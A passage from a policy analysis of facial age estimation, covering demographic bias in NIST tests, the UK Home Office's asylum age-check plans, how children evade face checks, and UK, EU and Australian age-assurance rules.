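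Yoti also improved, but more slowly. Between its first and third entries, the rate fell from 19 to 5 percent for East European girls and from 18 to 11 percent for East African girls. Dermalog's rate for East Asian girls initially rose, from 14 percent in its first entry to 29 percent in its second, while the rate for East Asian boys fell slightly.

By May 2026, demographic disparities were falling among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update. Innovatrics had brought its MAE for both men and women born in East Africa below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST marks a result yellow as a warning, and Cognitec had cut its MAE for East African women. Innovatrics's previous entry had the most unequal rates of all 33 algorithms in August 2025, with a Gini coefficient of 0.71, and admitted 17 percent of East African girls.

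But the reported gains are in the MAE, and Idemia's and Ondato's figures show that a system can have a similar MAE across groups and still admit some groups more often than others. Dermalog's rate of 1.7 percent for 17-year-olds in the same update is more direct evidence. If NIST still calculates that rate as an average over 12 groups, no group can be close to the 31 percent that Dermalog's previous entry reached for East European girls, because one group at 31 percent would raise the average to at least 2.6 percent. The ratio between the groups' rates could still be as large as before.

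### The UK's plan for asylum seekers

The dispute over bias has been sharpest over asylum decisions in the United Kingdom. Many people who arrive there to seek asylum have no documents that prove their age, and officials must decide whether to treat those who say they are children as children. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), a legal analysis, describes a guide that the Home Office published on 29 May 2026 on how it plans to use facial age estimation to support these initial decisions. According to POST, the department plans to test the software in 2026 and may use it to advise officers from 2027.

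In June 2026, WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, working with The Independent, published an investigation based on an internal government report of the Home Office's tests of facial age estimation. According to Ars Technica's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers’ faces for age checks* (2026), the systems regularly mistook children for adults and appeared to have serious bias problems, which affected the largest group of migrants whose age officials assessed in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) reports that the results were notably worse for Africans and calls on the government to scrap its plan to use the technology on asylum seekers.

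*EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) reports a joint letter making the same request to Alex Norris, the minister for border security and asylum. In July, children's charities warned that the software would push more child refugees into the adult system. In The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026), Maddie Harris of the Humans for Rights Network says the group already works with many children whom the existing process has classed as adults. The legal campaign group Foxglove complains that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, is refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments, and its *Email Shabana Mahmood* asks supporters to write to her.

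According to *Η Βρετανία σχεδιάζει να σαρώσει τα πρόσωπα των αιτούντων άσυλο*, hashmag.gr's Greek account of the WIRED story, the Home Office responded that the scans are an additional tool for border officers and do not replace or override human judgement. It said that in uncertain cases officials always treat people as children until a further assessment. It did not answer questions about how it would use the software in practice.

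The harm the software could do depends on those details. According to POST, the Home Office's guidance gives an MAE of about 2.5 years near the boundary of 16 to 18, with consistently higher errors for female faces. If estimates followed a bell curve centred on the true age, an MAE of that size would mean that about a third of people aged 16 and a half were estimated to be 18 or over. The software would therefore wrongly count against many children if officers treated an estimate of 18 as evidence of adulthood, but against few if they gave weight only to estimates of 25 or more. Even then, it would affect some groups more than others. In NIST's East African group, which includes people born in Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan, Regula's algorithm estimated that 7 percent of 17-year-old girls were 25 or older, compared with 0.3 percent of boys.

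The strongest argument for trying something else is that the existing process is also poor. POST gives official figures of 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, and officials first assessed the person as an adult in 43 percent of them. Of the people first judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17 percent later turned out to be children. If that share held for the whole year, officials wrongly treated roughly 470 children as adults. A 2025 inspection found their decisions inconsistent. A fair trial would compare officers who see the software's estimate with officers who don't, because accuracy figures for the software alone would not show how it affects officers' decisions. Officers may trust an estimate because it looks scientific, and abandon a correct first impression as easily as a wrong one.

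### What carries over to chatbots

In both asylum cases and chatbot access, the dangerous error is estimating a child to be older than they are, because the child then loses a protection. In both NIST's and the Home Office's tests, this error seems to happen more often to some African groups. The Home Office tested the products on the kinds of people it expected to see and found the problem before using them, which suggests that chatbot companies should ask for similar tests. A company would probably find it hard to justify a weaker check on its own users.

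A child seeking asylum whom officials wrongly class as an adult may end up in adult-only detention, while a 16-year-old who reaches the adult version of ChatGPT gets a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Children seeking asylum want officials to recognise them as children and will dispute a high estimate, but teenagers using a chatbot may want a high estimate and try to get one. An adult whose age ChatGPT underestimates can usually show an identity document, which many asylum seekers don't have.

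The Home Office, however, handles only thousands of disputed ages a year, and an officer sees each person. An uneven error rate at a chatbot used by many millions of minors could admit far more children, and no one would see any of them. If the check wrongly passed girls at a rate 5 percentage points higher than boys, it would admit an extra 50,000 girls for every million who tried it.

### Four remedies

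Developers and regulators most often suggest more representative training data as the remedy. Hanaoka and colleagues expect algorithms to differ in their biases because each developer trains on its own collection of pictures, and because neural networks tend to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data. Neurotechnology's second entry shows how much a developer can change, although the company may have changed more than its data. Balanced data alone is unlikely to be enough, since SwinAge's errors are larger for women even though its photographs come from a national register with almost as many women as men. Signs of age may be harder to read in some groups' faces, or people in those groups may vary more in how old they look.

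Raising the challenge age for everyone shrinks the gap in percentage points. With Yoti's latest August 2025 entry, moving from 25 to 28 cuts the share of 14- to 17-year-olds admitted from 5.6 to 1.4 percent for girls and from 0.8 to 0.3 percent for boys, so the gap falls from 4.8 points to 1.1. Most people aged 25 to 27 then need a second check, including men, even though few boys were admitted at the lower challenge age. The remedy is crude, but a service can apply it the same day without knowing anyone's sex or origin.

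A service could instead set a separate challenge age for each group, such as 28 for women and 25 for men. This works well if the software overestimates one group's ages by a constant amount, because a higher threshold cancels the bias for minors and adults alike, but it works badly if one group's errors are more scattered. Suppose the software has no bias for either sex, but its errors have a standard deviation of three years for males and four for females. With a threshold of 25, 0.6 percent of boys aged 17 and a half would pass, compared with 3.0 percent of girls the same age. Lowering the girls' rate to 0.6 percent would require a threshold of 27.5 for women. The service would then send 55 percent of 27-year-old women to the second check, but only 25 percent of men that age, whose threshold would still be 25.

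Separate thresholds would also be harder to defend legally than a single one. UK equality law generally forbids a service to treat someone less favourably because of their sex or race, even with a good reason, but it allows a uniform rule with uneven effects if the service can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A company using separate thresholds would also have to find out each user's sex and ethnicity, and ethnicity is among the categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Asking would give underage users a reason to lie, and estimating ethnicity from a face would be more intrusive than the age check itself. Retraining the software until its estimates are accurate for each group achieves the same correction without classifying users by sex or ethnicity.

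An appeal route directly helps only people whose age the software underestimates. Adults whom a chatbot puts in its teenage version need one, but a 15-year-old admitted as an adult will not appeal. The Information Commissioner's Office has warned of unfairness where people cannot challenge a decision, and POST lists the ability to do so as a safeguard, alongside testing and representative data. A good appeal route also indirectly protects minors, because a company that can reverse its mistakes about adults can set a stricter threshold.

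### Could a limit of 25 percent serve as a standard?

Companies could act on these gaps more easily if a standard set a maximum acceptable gap. Athar and colleagues note that the international framework for age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1, calls for error parity between groups. According to Marshalkin, NIST's digital identity guideline, SP 800-63-4, sets a numerical limit, requiring that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25 percent worse than that of the whole population. That guideline covers software that matches a face to an identity document, not software that estimates age.

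None of the 33 age estimators would have met that limit in August 2025. Regula's average error rate at age 17 is 2.4 percent, so its limit for any group would be 3.0 percent, but its rates for girls born in East and West Africa are 7 and 9 percent. Yoti exceeds its limit of 8.4 percent for five of the 12 groups. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm comes closest to passing, with an error rate for its worst group about 30 percent above its average. But it also admits more than half of all 17-year-olds, so a regulator who applied only this limit would rank the least protective product as the fairest.

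The limit is also very hard to test at low error rates. For software that admits 2 percent of 17-year-olds, the tolerance is half a percentage point, and measuring a group's rate that precisely takes about 3,000 photographs of 17-year-olds from that group. NIST's smallest group has 316. A supplier could fail by chance, or pass because its test was too small to show a difference. The result would also depend on how finely the tester divided people. Software that passed a comparison of girls with boys might fail once each sex was divided by region of birth.

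A cap on the rate for the worst-off group would suit age checks better, because a product could not meet it by being equally bad for everyone. The rule might be that no more than 5 percent of 17-year-olds in any group may pass, and a few hundred photographs per group would then be enough to catch a serious failure. No algorithm met a 5 percent cap at a challenge age of 25 in August 2025. Idemia's newer entry came nearest, at 7 percent for West African girls, and a service using it could probably meet the cap by raising the challenge age a little. The rule would also need a second cap, on the share of adults in any group who fail both the face check and the fallback, since a company could otherwise meet the first by turning away almost everyone.

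## How users get past face checks, and how often they succeed

NIST's error rates leave out people who try to fool the software. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot can make their face look older, repeat the check until they pass, hold a fake face up to the camera, replace the camera feed with a fake video, get an adult to take the check, or avoid the check altogether. These methods defeat different steps, so a defence against one often doesn't stop another. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, European Commission guidelines treat an age-check method that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, and they assess ease of bypass separately from accuracy.

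### Making a face look older

A liveness test passes anyone who is physically present, so the age estimator has to handle disguises on its own, and it may not have learned to. Adults have facial hair and wear make-up more often than children do, so a network trained on ordinary photographs can come to treat stubble or lipstick as evidence of age. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, cite a WIRED report about one child who passed an online check with a fake moustache, and they set out to measure how often such changes work.

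The researchers tested seven research models, none of them a commercial age check. FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age are ordinary age estimators. Developers trained SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 on captioned pictures, then tuned them to sort faces into age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general models that answer questions about images, and the researchers asked them how old the person looked.

The photographs showed children aged roughly 3 to 13 and came from the public photo collections UTKFace, Adience and FairFace. Each child appeared in one unaltered image and four altered ones, in which software had drawn stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick. The drawings were deliberately crude, to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. The researchers also made realistic versions with an image generator.

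The models had to judge whether each child was 13 or over, with no margin. The flip rate is the share of children correctly judged under 13 in the original picture whom the model judged to be 13 or over in the altered one. The table gives averages over all models and collections, and the range covers the 21 combinations of model and collection.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn (%) | Range, drawn (%) | Flip rate, realistic (%) | Years added, drawn | Years added, realistic |
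|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8 | 0.2 to 61.4 | 36.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Lipstick | 9.9 | 0.1 to 39.5 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Eye make-up | 4.8 | 0.1 to 22.4 | 9.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Moustache | 2.5 | 0.0 to 8.4 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Before any change, the models judged 12.1 percent of the children to be 13 or over. Drawn stubble raised that to 28.8 percent. The drawn moustache, the disguise closest to the one in the news story, had almost no effect on average and slightly lowered MiVOLO's age estimates on two of the three collections.

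Models with similar accuracy on unaltered faces differed widely in their resistance to disguise. LLaVA-1.6, ViT-Age and the FairFace model all had a mean absolute error between 3.2 and 3.4 years. But on the UTKFace pictures, drawn stubble reversed 7.3 percent of LLaVA's correct decisions, 19.0 percent of FairFace's and 37.3 percent of ViT-Age's. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training data or design may explain its resistance, but they didn't test this.

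The effect also varied by race and sex. On the FairFace photographs, stubble flipped 24.0 percent of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7 percent for Black children, against 17.7 percent for white and 13.9 percent for East Asian children. Lipstick flipped the most decisions for Black children (11.4 percent) and the fewest for East Asian children (6.1 percent). Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes. Eye make-up flipped 4.8 percent of decisions for girls and 2.4 percent for boys, and lipstick flipped 10.2 and 7.8 percent. The gaps for stubble (19.2 and 17.9 percent) and moustaches (2.0 and 1.9 percent) are small and could be due to chance, and the researchers give no margins of error for these groups. The make-up result matters more because most of NIST's algorithms already admit more girls than boys without any disguise.

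Sarridis and colleagues then tried a fix that left each model unchanged. They trained a small classifier on the model's features to predict whether a face was over or under the age limit. The training pictures included disguised children, in numbers equal to 1, 5 or 10 percent of the underage pictures. The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods meant to stop a network relying on misleading cues. The most reliable, called BPA, groups pictures with similar features and changes how much each group counts in training.

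With only 1 percent of disguised pictures in training, the classifier built on MiVOLO correctly judged 59.2 percent of children under the most effective disguise after ordinary training, and 93.0 percent after BPA. After BPA, drawn stubble changed between 0.7 and 5.8 percent of decisions, depending on the model. This is a large improvement, but the test used the same four drawn changes as the training, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle other disguises. The BPA results also cover only children. A classifier that judged more people underage would do well on both published measures while sending more adults to a second check.

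None of these rates carries over directly to a chatbot's check, because the disguises were digital edits, most of the children were far younger than 17, and the threshold had no margin. A seven-year margin would limit the effect of a small shift. If a disguise added 2.9 years to every estimate, a challenge age of 25 would work like one of about 22, and Regula's algorithm would pass between 5 and 10 percent of 17-year-olds instead of 2.4 percent. But drawn stubble added 8.6 years to MiVOLO's estimates on the FairFace photographs. A shift that large at 17 would exceed the margin, and more than half of 17-year-olds would probably pass.

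### Trying again

A user whose estimate falls just short can take another selfie and hope for a higher one. In *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the online safety regulator eSafety found that some platforms had allowed more than ten attempts with the same method. Good practice is no more than five. According to FBC News, eSafety's head, Julie Inman Grant, later said that one platform had let users make an average of 24 face-check attempts a day, a practice it has since reversed.

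The effect of repeated attempts depends on how much a person's estimate varies. If a proportion *p* of users pass on one attempt and each attempt is a fresh draw, the share who pass at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With Persona's average error in the Australian trial, about 22 percent of people aged 14 and a half would pass a challenge age of 16 on one attempt. Five independent attempts would raise that to 71 percent, and 24 attempts to more than 99 percent. The last two figures are upper limits because part of the error stays the same from one picture to the next, as Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits showed. A teenager whose age the software consistently estimates as 13 gains little from trying again. The true figure for five attempts therefore lies between 22 and 71 percent.

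The obvious defence is to cap the number of attempts. A service could also average the estimates from all attempts, which would remove most of the benefit of a lucky picture. Neither measure helps if the user can start again later. eSafety describes a case in which a 15-year-old passes a face check, the father reports the account, and the child keeps it by passing the same kind of check again. eSafety's guidance is that platforms should require a stronger method the second time, such as a check through a bank or an identity document.

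### Fake faces in front of the camera

Some liveness systems try to catch photographs, screens and masks by looking for signs of paper, pixels or silicone in the picture. Others ask the user to move, or change the light from the screen, and check that the face responds as a real one would. According to Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance*, eSafety's guidance covers the need for such software alongside facial age estimation.

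ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a system detects fakes. A laboratory presents both fakes and real people to the system and reports two error rates. One is the share of fakes the system accepts, calculated separately for each kind of fake. The other is the share of real people it rejects. Testers need both rates because a system that rejected everyone would accept no fakes. The standard covers how to measure these rates but doesn't set acceptable levels.

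The separate rates matter for interpreting iBeta's test of Yoti's software, in which every fake failed. With only 150 attempts for each kind of fake, the true success rate of any one kind could still be as high as about 2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for all three kinds together. When NIST tested software-only liveness detection in 2023, the detectors' performance depended heavily on the kind of fake. Those results are now out of date because image generators have improved a great deal since. The Australian trial is more recent, but it lists only a "Pass" for each scenario, with no rates to compare.

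In July 2025, soon after new duties took effect in the UK, technology journalists reported that a video-game character's face had passed the age check on Discord, a chat service. This is the best-known failure outside a laboratory, but it is an anecdote and doesn't show how many users got through that way. Games can make a face move, so a liveness test that relies only on movement is a poor defence against this method.

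### False video

Some users with technical skill can bypass the camera and feed the software a recording or a computer-generated face, which is called an injection attack. A test like iBeta's does not cover this, because iBeta put its fakes in front of a phone's camera.

Services defend against injection mainly through checks on the device. They can check that nobody has modified the app and that the video comes from the phone's own camera. They can also make a random request, which rules out an old recording but might not rule out a face generated live. These checks are easier in a phone app than in a web browser on a laptop, where the service controls much less. The two large government surveys of children in 2026, in the UK and Australia, had no separate question about injection, so they give no rate for it.

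### An adult's face

A face check can work correctly and still let a child through if an adult takes it for them. The system detects a live person and may estimate the adult's age accurately. Borrowing an adult's account is even simpler, because its owner has already passed the check.

A service can defend itself by asking for another selfie later and comparing it with the first. This is face recognition, which age estimation is supposed to avoid, and someone must keep the first selfie or a template of it. Alternatively, the service can keep monitoring how the account is used. ChatGPT seems to have neither defence, since Persona soon deletes the selfie and OpenAI stops predicting the account's age once its owner passes the check.

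Parents are the adults most likely to help children get around age checks, but in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the UK government, only 4 percent of all children said a parent had actively helped them do so. They may have meant any kind of age check, including one that only asks for a date of birth.

### Avoiding the check in the UK

Since July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act has required services to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from the most harmful content. Some people responded by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere and can make a user appear to be in another country. Ofcom figures cited by BMG Research show that daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million after the duties began, then fell to 900,000 by November, still about a fifth above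 the earlier level implied by the doubling. These figures are measured, but they don't show how many of the users were children and how many were adults who disliked the checks.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Ten percent of all the children said they had used settings or tools that change their apparent location to get past an age check. The figure was 6 percent at ages 11 to 12, 13 percent at 13 to 15 and 11 percent at 16 to 17. The answers are self-reported, and for most of the sample a parent began the questionnaire before handing over the device, so some children may not have admitted doing this.

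The survey's headline figure, that 39 percent of children had got around an age check, is a poor guide to face checks because it includes tick boxes and dates of birth, and only 26 percent of the children had ever encountered facial age estimation. Among those who got past a check by pretending to be someone old enough, 45 percent gave a false date of birth and 6 percent, or about 1.4 percent of all children, used altered images or disguises. Even if all of them were trying to beat a face check, they would be roughly one in 18 of the children who had encountered one. Disguise therefore seems much rarer than the laboratory results would allow. Since the survey doesn't count failed disguises separately, it can't show whether children rarely try or rarely succeed.

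Fifty-three percent of the children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid age checks, 37 percent because it had none and 34 percent because they knew its checks were easy to get around. Games and messaging apps were the services they most often chose for having no check. Chatbot companies can do least about this kind of evasion, since a teenager whom ChatGPT restricts can switch to a companion app that doesn't check age.

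A location tool helps users avoid an age check only if the service checks ages in some countries and not in others. In November 2025, for example, Character.AI's check covered only the United States. A company that applies the same check everywhere removes the incentive to use such a tool, but it also asks for selfies from people whose governments don't require them.

### Australia after December 2025

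Australia's rule offers the largest field evidence so far. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. That is the number of accounts, not children, and some of the accounts were probably dormant.

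For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and again three months later. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The 357 children who still had one could choose several reasons:

| Reason for still having an account | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2 |
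| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1 |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2 |
| Another method, such as make-up tricks or someone else's ID | 12.0 |
| A parent helped | 10.9 |
| The child opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5 |
| A VPN | 7.4 |

None of these figures is a success rate for evasion, because the table leaves out children who tried a trick and lost the account anyway. The table does show that children more often kept accounts because no check took place than because they tricked one. One parent wrote that the software had judged two children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16, a mistake that falls under the 18.2 percent of ordinary errors.

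Some platforms added to those errors. eSafety's March report says that at least one of them invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. Many 14- and 15-year-olds would have tried, and face checks are least reliable near the age limit.

*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers who had worked on the government's age assurance trial opened 50 accounts on nine platforms, giving their age as 16. No platform asked for proof. The testers blame the stage before the face check, when software estimates a person's age band from their activity and sends doubtful cases on to be checked. A new account has little activity to judge, which was also the problem when testers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT.

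A British study reported in South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) found that 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media three months into the ban. eSafety's survey found that use of the restricted platforms fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Account ownership is a fairer measure of what platforms achieved, because the rule forbids accounts rather than use, and anyone can watch YouTube without logging in.

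### What a better estimator would change

Suppose that a share *e* of minors use a method that beats any estimator, such as an adult's face or a false location, and that the software wrongly passes a share *p* of the rest. The share of minors who get in is then

e + (1 − e) × p.

The table applies this to 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. It uses the August 2025 rates for Yoti's algorithm (6.7 percent) and Regula's (2.4 percent), and includes a hypothetical estimator that never passes a minor.

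| Minors who evade the check (%) | Admitted, Yoti's rate (%) | Admitted, Regula's rate (%) | Admitted, perfect estimator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 20 |

Replacing Yoti's algorithm with Regula's cuts the number of 17-year-olds admitted by almost two thirds if none of them evade the check, by about a quarter if 10 percent do, and by about a seventh if 20 percent do. At the 10 and 20 percent evasion rates, a perfect estimator would not help much more. The company would do more good by spending its money on preventing evasion than on a more accurate estimator.

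It's hard to say which row describes a real chatbot. In Britain, 11 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds reported using location tools. That is higher than both algorithms' error rates, but it includes anyone who has ever used them, on any service and against any check, while the error rates are for a single attempt. In Australia, if the face check had caught every child who kept an account through a wrong estimate, account ownership would have fallen from 42.1 to about 34 percent. The real gain would have been smaller, since some of those children also gave other reasons for keeping their accounts. If a platform began to check everyone, far more children would go through the face check, and the check's accuracy would matter more than it did in those three months.

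Evasion may also grow as checks improve. eSafety thinks that Australian children seldom used workarounds because they had little need to. If so, its figures understate how often children would use them under a strict check. But among British children who had got around a check, 44 percent said that harder or more accurate checks would make them less likely to do it again, and 12 percent said that nothing would.

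## What online safety laws require of an age check

Online safety laws mostly don't set a target for how strict a chatbot's age check must be. Ofcom in the UK, the European Commission and Australia's eSafety have each described what makes a check good, and each accepts facial age estimation in at least some circumstances, but none has set a maximum share of minors who may pass. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for pornography sites and social media, so whether a law applies to a chatbot often depends on what else the product does.

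| Jurisdiction | Are chatbots covered? | Accepted checks | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Only if they search the web, connect users with one another or can generate pornography | Seven listed methods, including face estimation with a challenge age | None |
| EU | Mainly when they are part of an online platform | Verification for the highest risks, estimation for lesser ones | None |
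| Australia | Yes under industry codes, but not under the under-16 account rule | Several, including face estimation | None |
| US | Depends on the state | Depends on the state; California's chatbot law demands no check | None in California's chatbot law |

### Ofcom's "highly effective" standard

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to keep children away from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content. A service that allows such content must use age assurance that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Fines for breaking the rules can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to POST.

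Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) lists seven methods that can meet the standard: facial age estimation, matching a selfie to a photo ID, checks through a bank, credit card checks, checks through a mobile phone operator, estimation based on where else someone has used their email address, and digital identity services. Companies may use other methods, and choosing one from the list does not guarantee compliance, because Ofcom judges the whole process. The Act rules out self-declaration. Ofcom also rejects debit cards, which children can hold, and terms of service that merely forbid under-18s to join.

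Technical accuracy is one of four criteria the process has to meet. It is how well a method determines age in laboratory conditions. Ofcom suggests measures such as the false positive rate for a yes/no check and the standard deviation for an estimate in years, but it sets no threshold for any of them. The company only has to be "satisfied" with the results. If it uses estimation, it should also set a challenge age that suits the software's limits. In Ofcom's example, testing shows a "significant risk" that the software will misjudge a 17-year-old's age by seven years, and a challenge age of 25 addresses that risk. Regula's algorithm estimates that 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds are 25 or over, and Yoti's 6.7 percent. Ofcom doesn't define "significant", so a company could not tell from the guidance whether either figure is acceptable.

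Robustness is how well the method works in real use, with bad lighting, poor cameras and children who try to cheat. Ofcom accepts that some children will get through, and asks companies to counter the tricks that children can easily find and might reasonably be expected to use. It suggests liveness detection, and repeat checks to catch shared accounts and children whom the first check wrongly passed. OpenAI, by contrast, stops predicting a ChatGPT user's age once the user has passed Persona's check.

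Reliability means that the same or similar inputs should produce the same or similar results, and that those results should come from trustworthy evidence. Face estimators have some difficulty producing consistent results, as Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits showed. Ofcom expects companies to monitor such variation and find its cause, but again sets no limit on it.

Ofcom's fairness criterion concerns bias in the age-check method. Companies should test the method on people who resemble their users, compare errors between groups and be satisfied that there is no "significant bias", a phrase that does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. A separate accessibility principle covers people who have no identity document.

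### Which chatbots fall under the UK rules

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Online Safety*, calls this a "legal loophole".

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions may still have no duty to check ages. ChatGPT searches the web, which probably makes at least that function a search service under the Act, but Ofcom notes in its July 2026 report that the Act does not require search services to use highly effective age assurance. A companion app whose users publish characters for one another looks more like a social media service, and would need highly effective age assurance if it allowed the most harmful kinds of content. A chatbot that generates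 pornographic images needs it too. The Act's definition of the pornography that services must keep from children excludes material consisting only of text, so the erotic chat that OpenAI postponed might have launched in Britain without triggering the duty, as long as it contained no images.

The government has begun to close the gap without requiring age checks. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that it is set to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Osborne Clarke says ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services. Illegal content is illegal for adults too, so a chatbot could comply with the illegal content rules without knowing anyone's age.

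Age limits for AI chatbots may instead come from the government, which in June 2026 was preparing restrictions for under-16s that would cover both chatbots and social media, according to Stanciuc's *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (2026). A DCMS press release of 7 December, *Childhood first* (2026), gives May 2027 as the date for the social media restrictions. Ofcom is still at an earlier stage on AI companions. In November it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper about how people in the UK use them and what that could mean for online safety.

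### What Ofcom found when it looked at real checks

The July 2026 report draws on data from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, but no chatbots. The 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Facial age estimation was the most widely offered method, offered by 91 percent of the services, followed by photo ID matching at 84 percent.

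Ofcom also reports how many users were classed as adults under each method. A "pass" here means an estimated or recorded age of 18 or over, or above the challenge age where there was one.

| Method | Users who passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Open banking | 96 |
| Photo ID matching | 73 |
| Facial age estimation | 58 |
| Email-based estimation | 56 |
| Digital identity services | 51 |
| Mobile operator checks | 44 |
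| Credit card checks | 40 |

None of these figures is an error rate, and Ofcom warns against reading them as a direct measure of effectiveness. The 42 percent who failed the face check include 15-year-olds whom it rightly stopped and 22-year-olds whom a challenge age sent to another check, and nobody knows the proportions. A low figure for credit cards probably reflects who has one to hand more than how well the check works. The appeals data are even more limited, because only six services could give the number of appeals they had upheld.

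Ofcom's finding on age prediction, which it calls age inference, matters most for chatbots because ChatGPT and Character.AI both use prediction to decide who sees the face check. Some of the social media services that children use most also rely on prediction, and Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the models, which may have missed large numbers of children. Ofcom never put the method on its list, and services that use it should now replace it or add a listed method unless they have reliable evidence that their model is highly effective. If this standard applied to ChatGPT and Character.AI, a good selfie check would not be enough, because a teenager whom the predictor takes for an adult never reaches it. OpenAI's predictor at times took 12 percent of minors for adults, which would be hard to present as evidence of a highly effective system.

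### A separate standard for a limit of 16

Ofcom's existing guidance covers only checks on whether someone is 18, so ministers asked it what would work at 16. It published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. Four of the seven methods in that guidance also qualify at 16: checks through a bank, photo ID matching, facial age estimation and digital identity services. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* that the other three (credit cards, mobile operators and email history) remain available to adults. Adults will face the same checks as teenagers, although people with existing accounts may be exempt if the service already holds reliable evidence of their age.

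Facial age estimation stays on the list, but in a much reduced role. Geist (2026) explains in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* that even the best algorithms err by nearly two years on teenagers, so a 15-year-old can easily pass for 17. Ofcom concluded that an age limit of 16 would probably need a challenge age above 18. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then fail the face check and need a photo ID, which some would have to obtain.

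The error that the Australian trial measured for Persona's product gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a challenge age of 19 and errors that follow a bell curve, about 4 percent of people aged 15 and a half would pass, while about 90 percent of those aged 16 and a half and 78 percent of those aged 17 and a half would fail. The face check would therefore send most people in the disputed age group to another check.

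Geist, a Canadian law professor, nonetheless prefers Britain's order to that of his own government, which plans to introduce a similar ban under Bill C-34 before creating the commission that is supposed to set the standards for age checks.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to protect their privacy, safety and security. It does not oblige platforms to check ages, or to collect additional personal data to find out who is a minor. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes the five tests that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this requirement apply to an age-check method: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. All but non-intrusiveness resemble Ofcom's criteria. Under that test, a platform choosing between comparably effective methods must use the less intrusive one.

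The European Commission does not regard a selfie as comparable to a passport for checking whether someone is 18. Its guidelines recommend age verification for pornography, gambling and other high-risk products, and where national law sets a minimum age. They recommend estimation for medium risks and for lower age limits that a platform sets in its own terms. For adult material, they treat estimation as at most a temporary measure until suitable verification is available. A face check with a challenge age of 25 could therefore satisfy Ofcom and still be second best to verification under the Commission's guidelines. Neither regulator gives a false positive rate at which estimation would become good enough.

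This scheme covers chatbots only in part. The guidelines apply to platforms that publish their users' content, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't publication. They do recommend that platforms with built-in chatbots not switch them on automatically for minors. A chatbot large enough to count as a very large search engine would have to assess and reduce wider risks, and the Act names age assurance as one way to reduce them.

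Data protection law covers every chatbot that handles personal data. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must make reasonable efforts to check that the user is old enough to consent or that a parent has agreed. The minimum age is between 13 and 16, depending on the country. As *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* points out, the companies that run age checks usually fall under the same rule. They would have to know a person's age before they could tell whether they needed a parent's permission to check it.

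National law can be stricter. Germany allows pornography only in closed groups of users, with an approved identity check and secure authentication at every visit, but requires only a "plausible" check for material rated 16 and over. German law also entitles people to use digital services anonymously or under a pseudonym where that is technically feasible and reasonable, which is in tension with checks that require an account.

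### Australia

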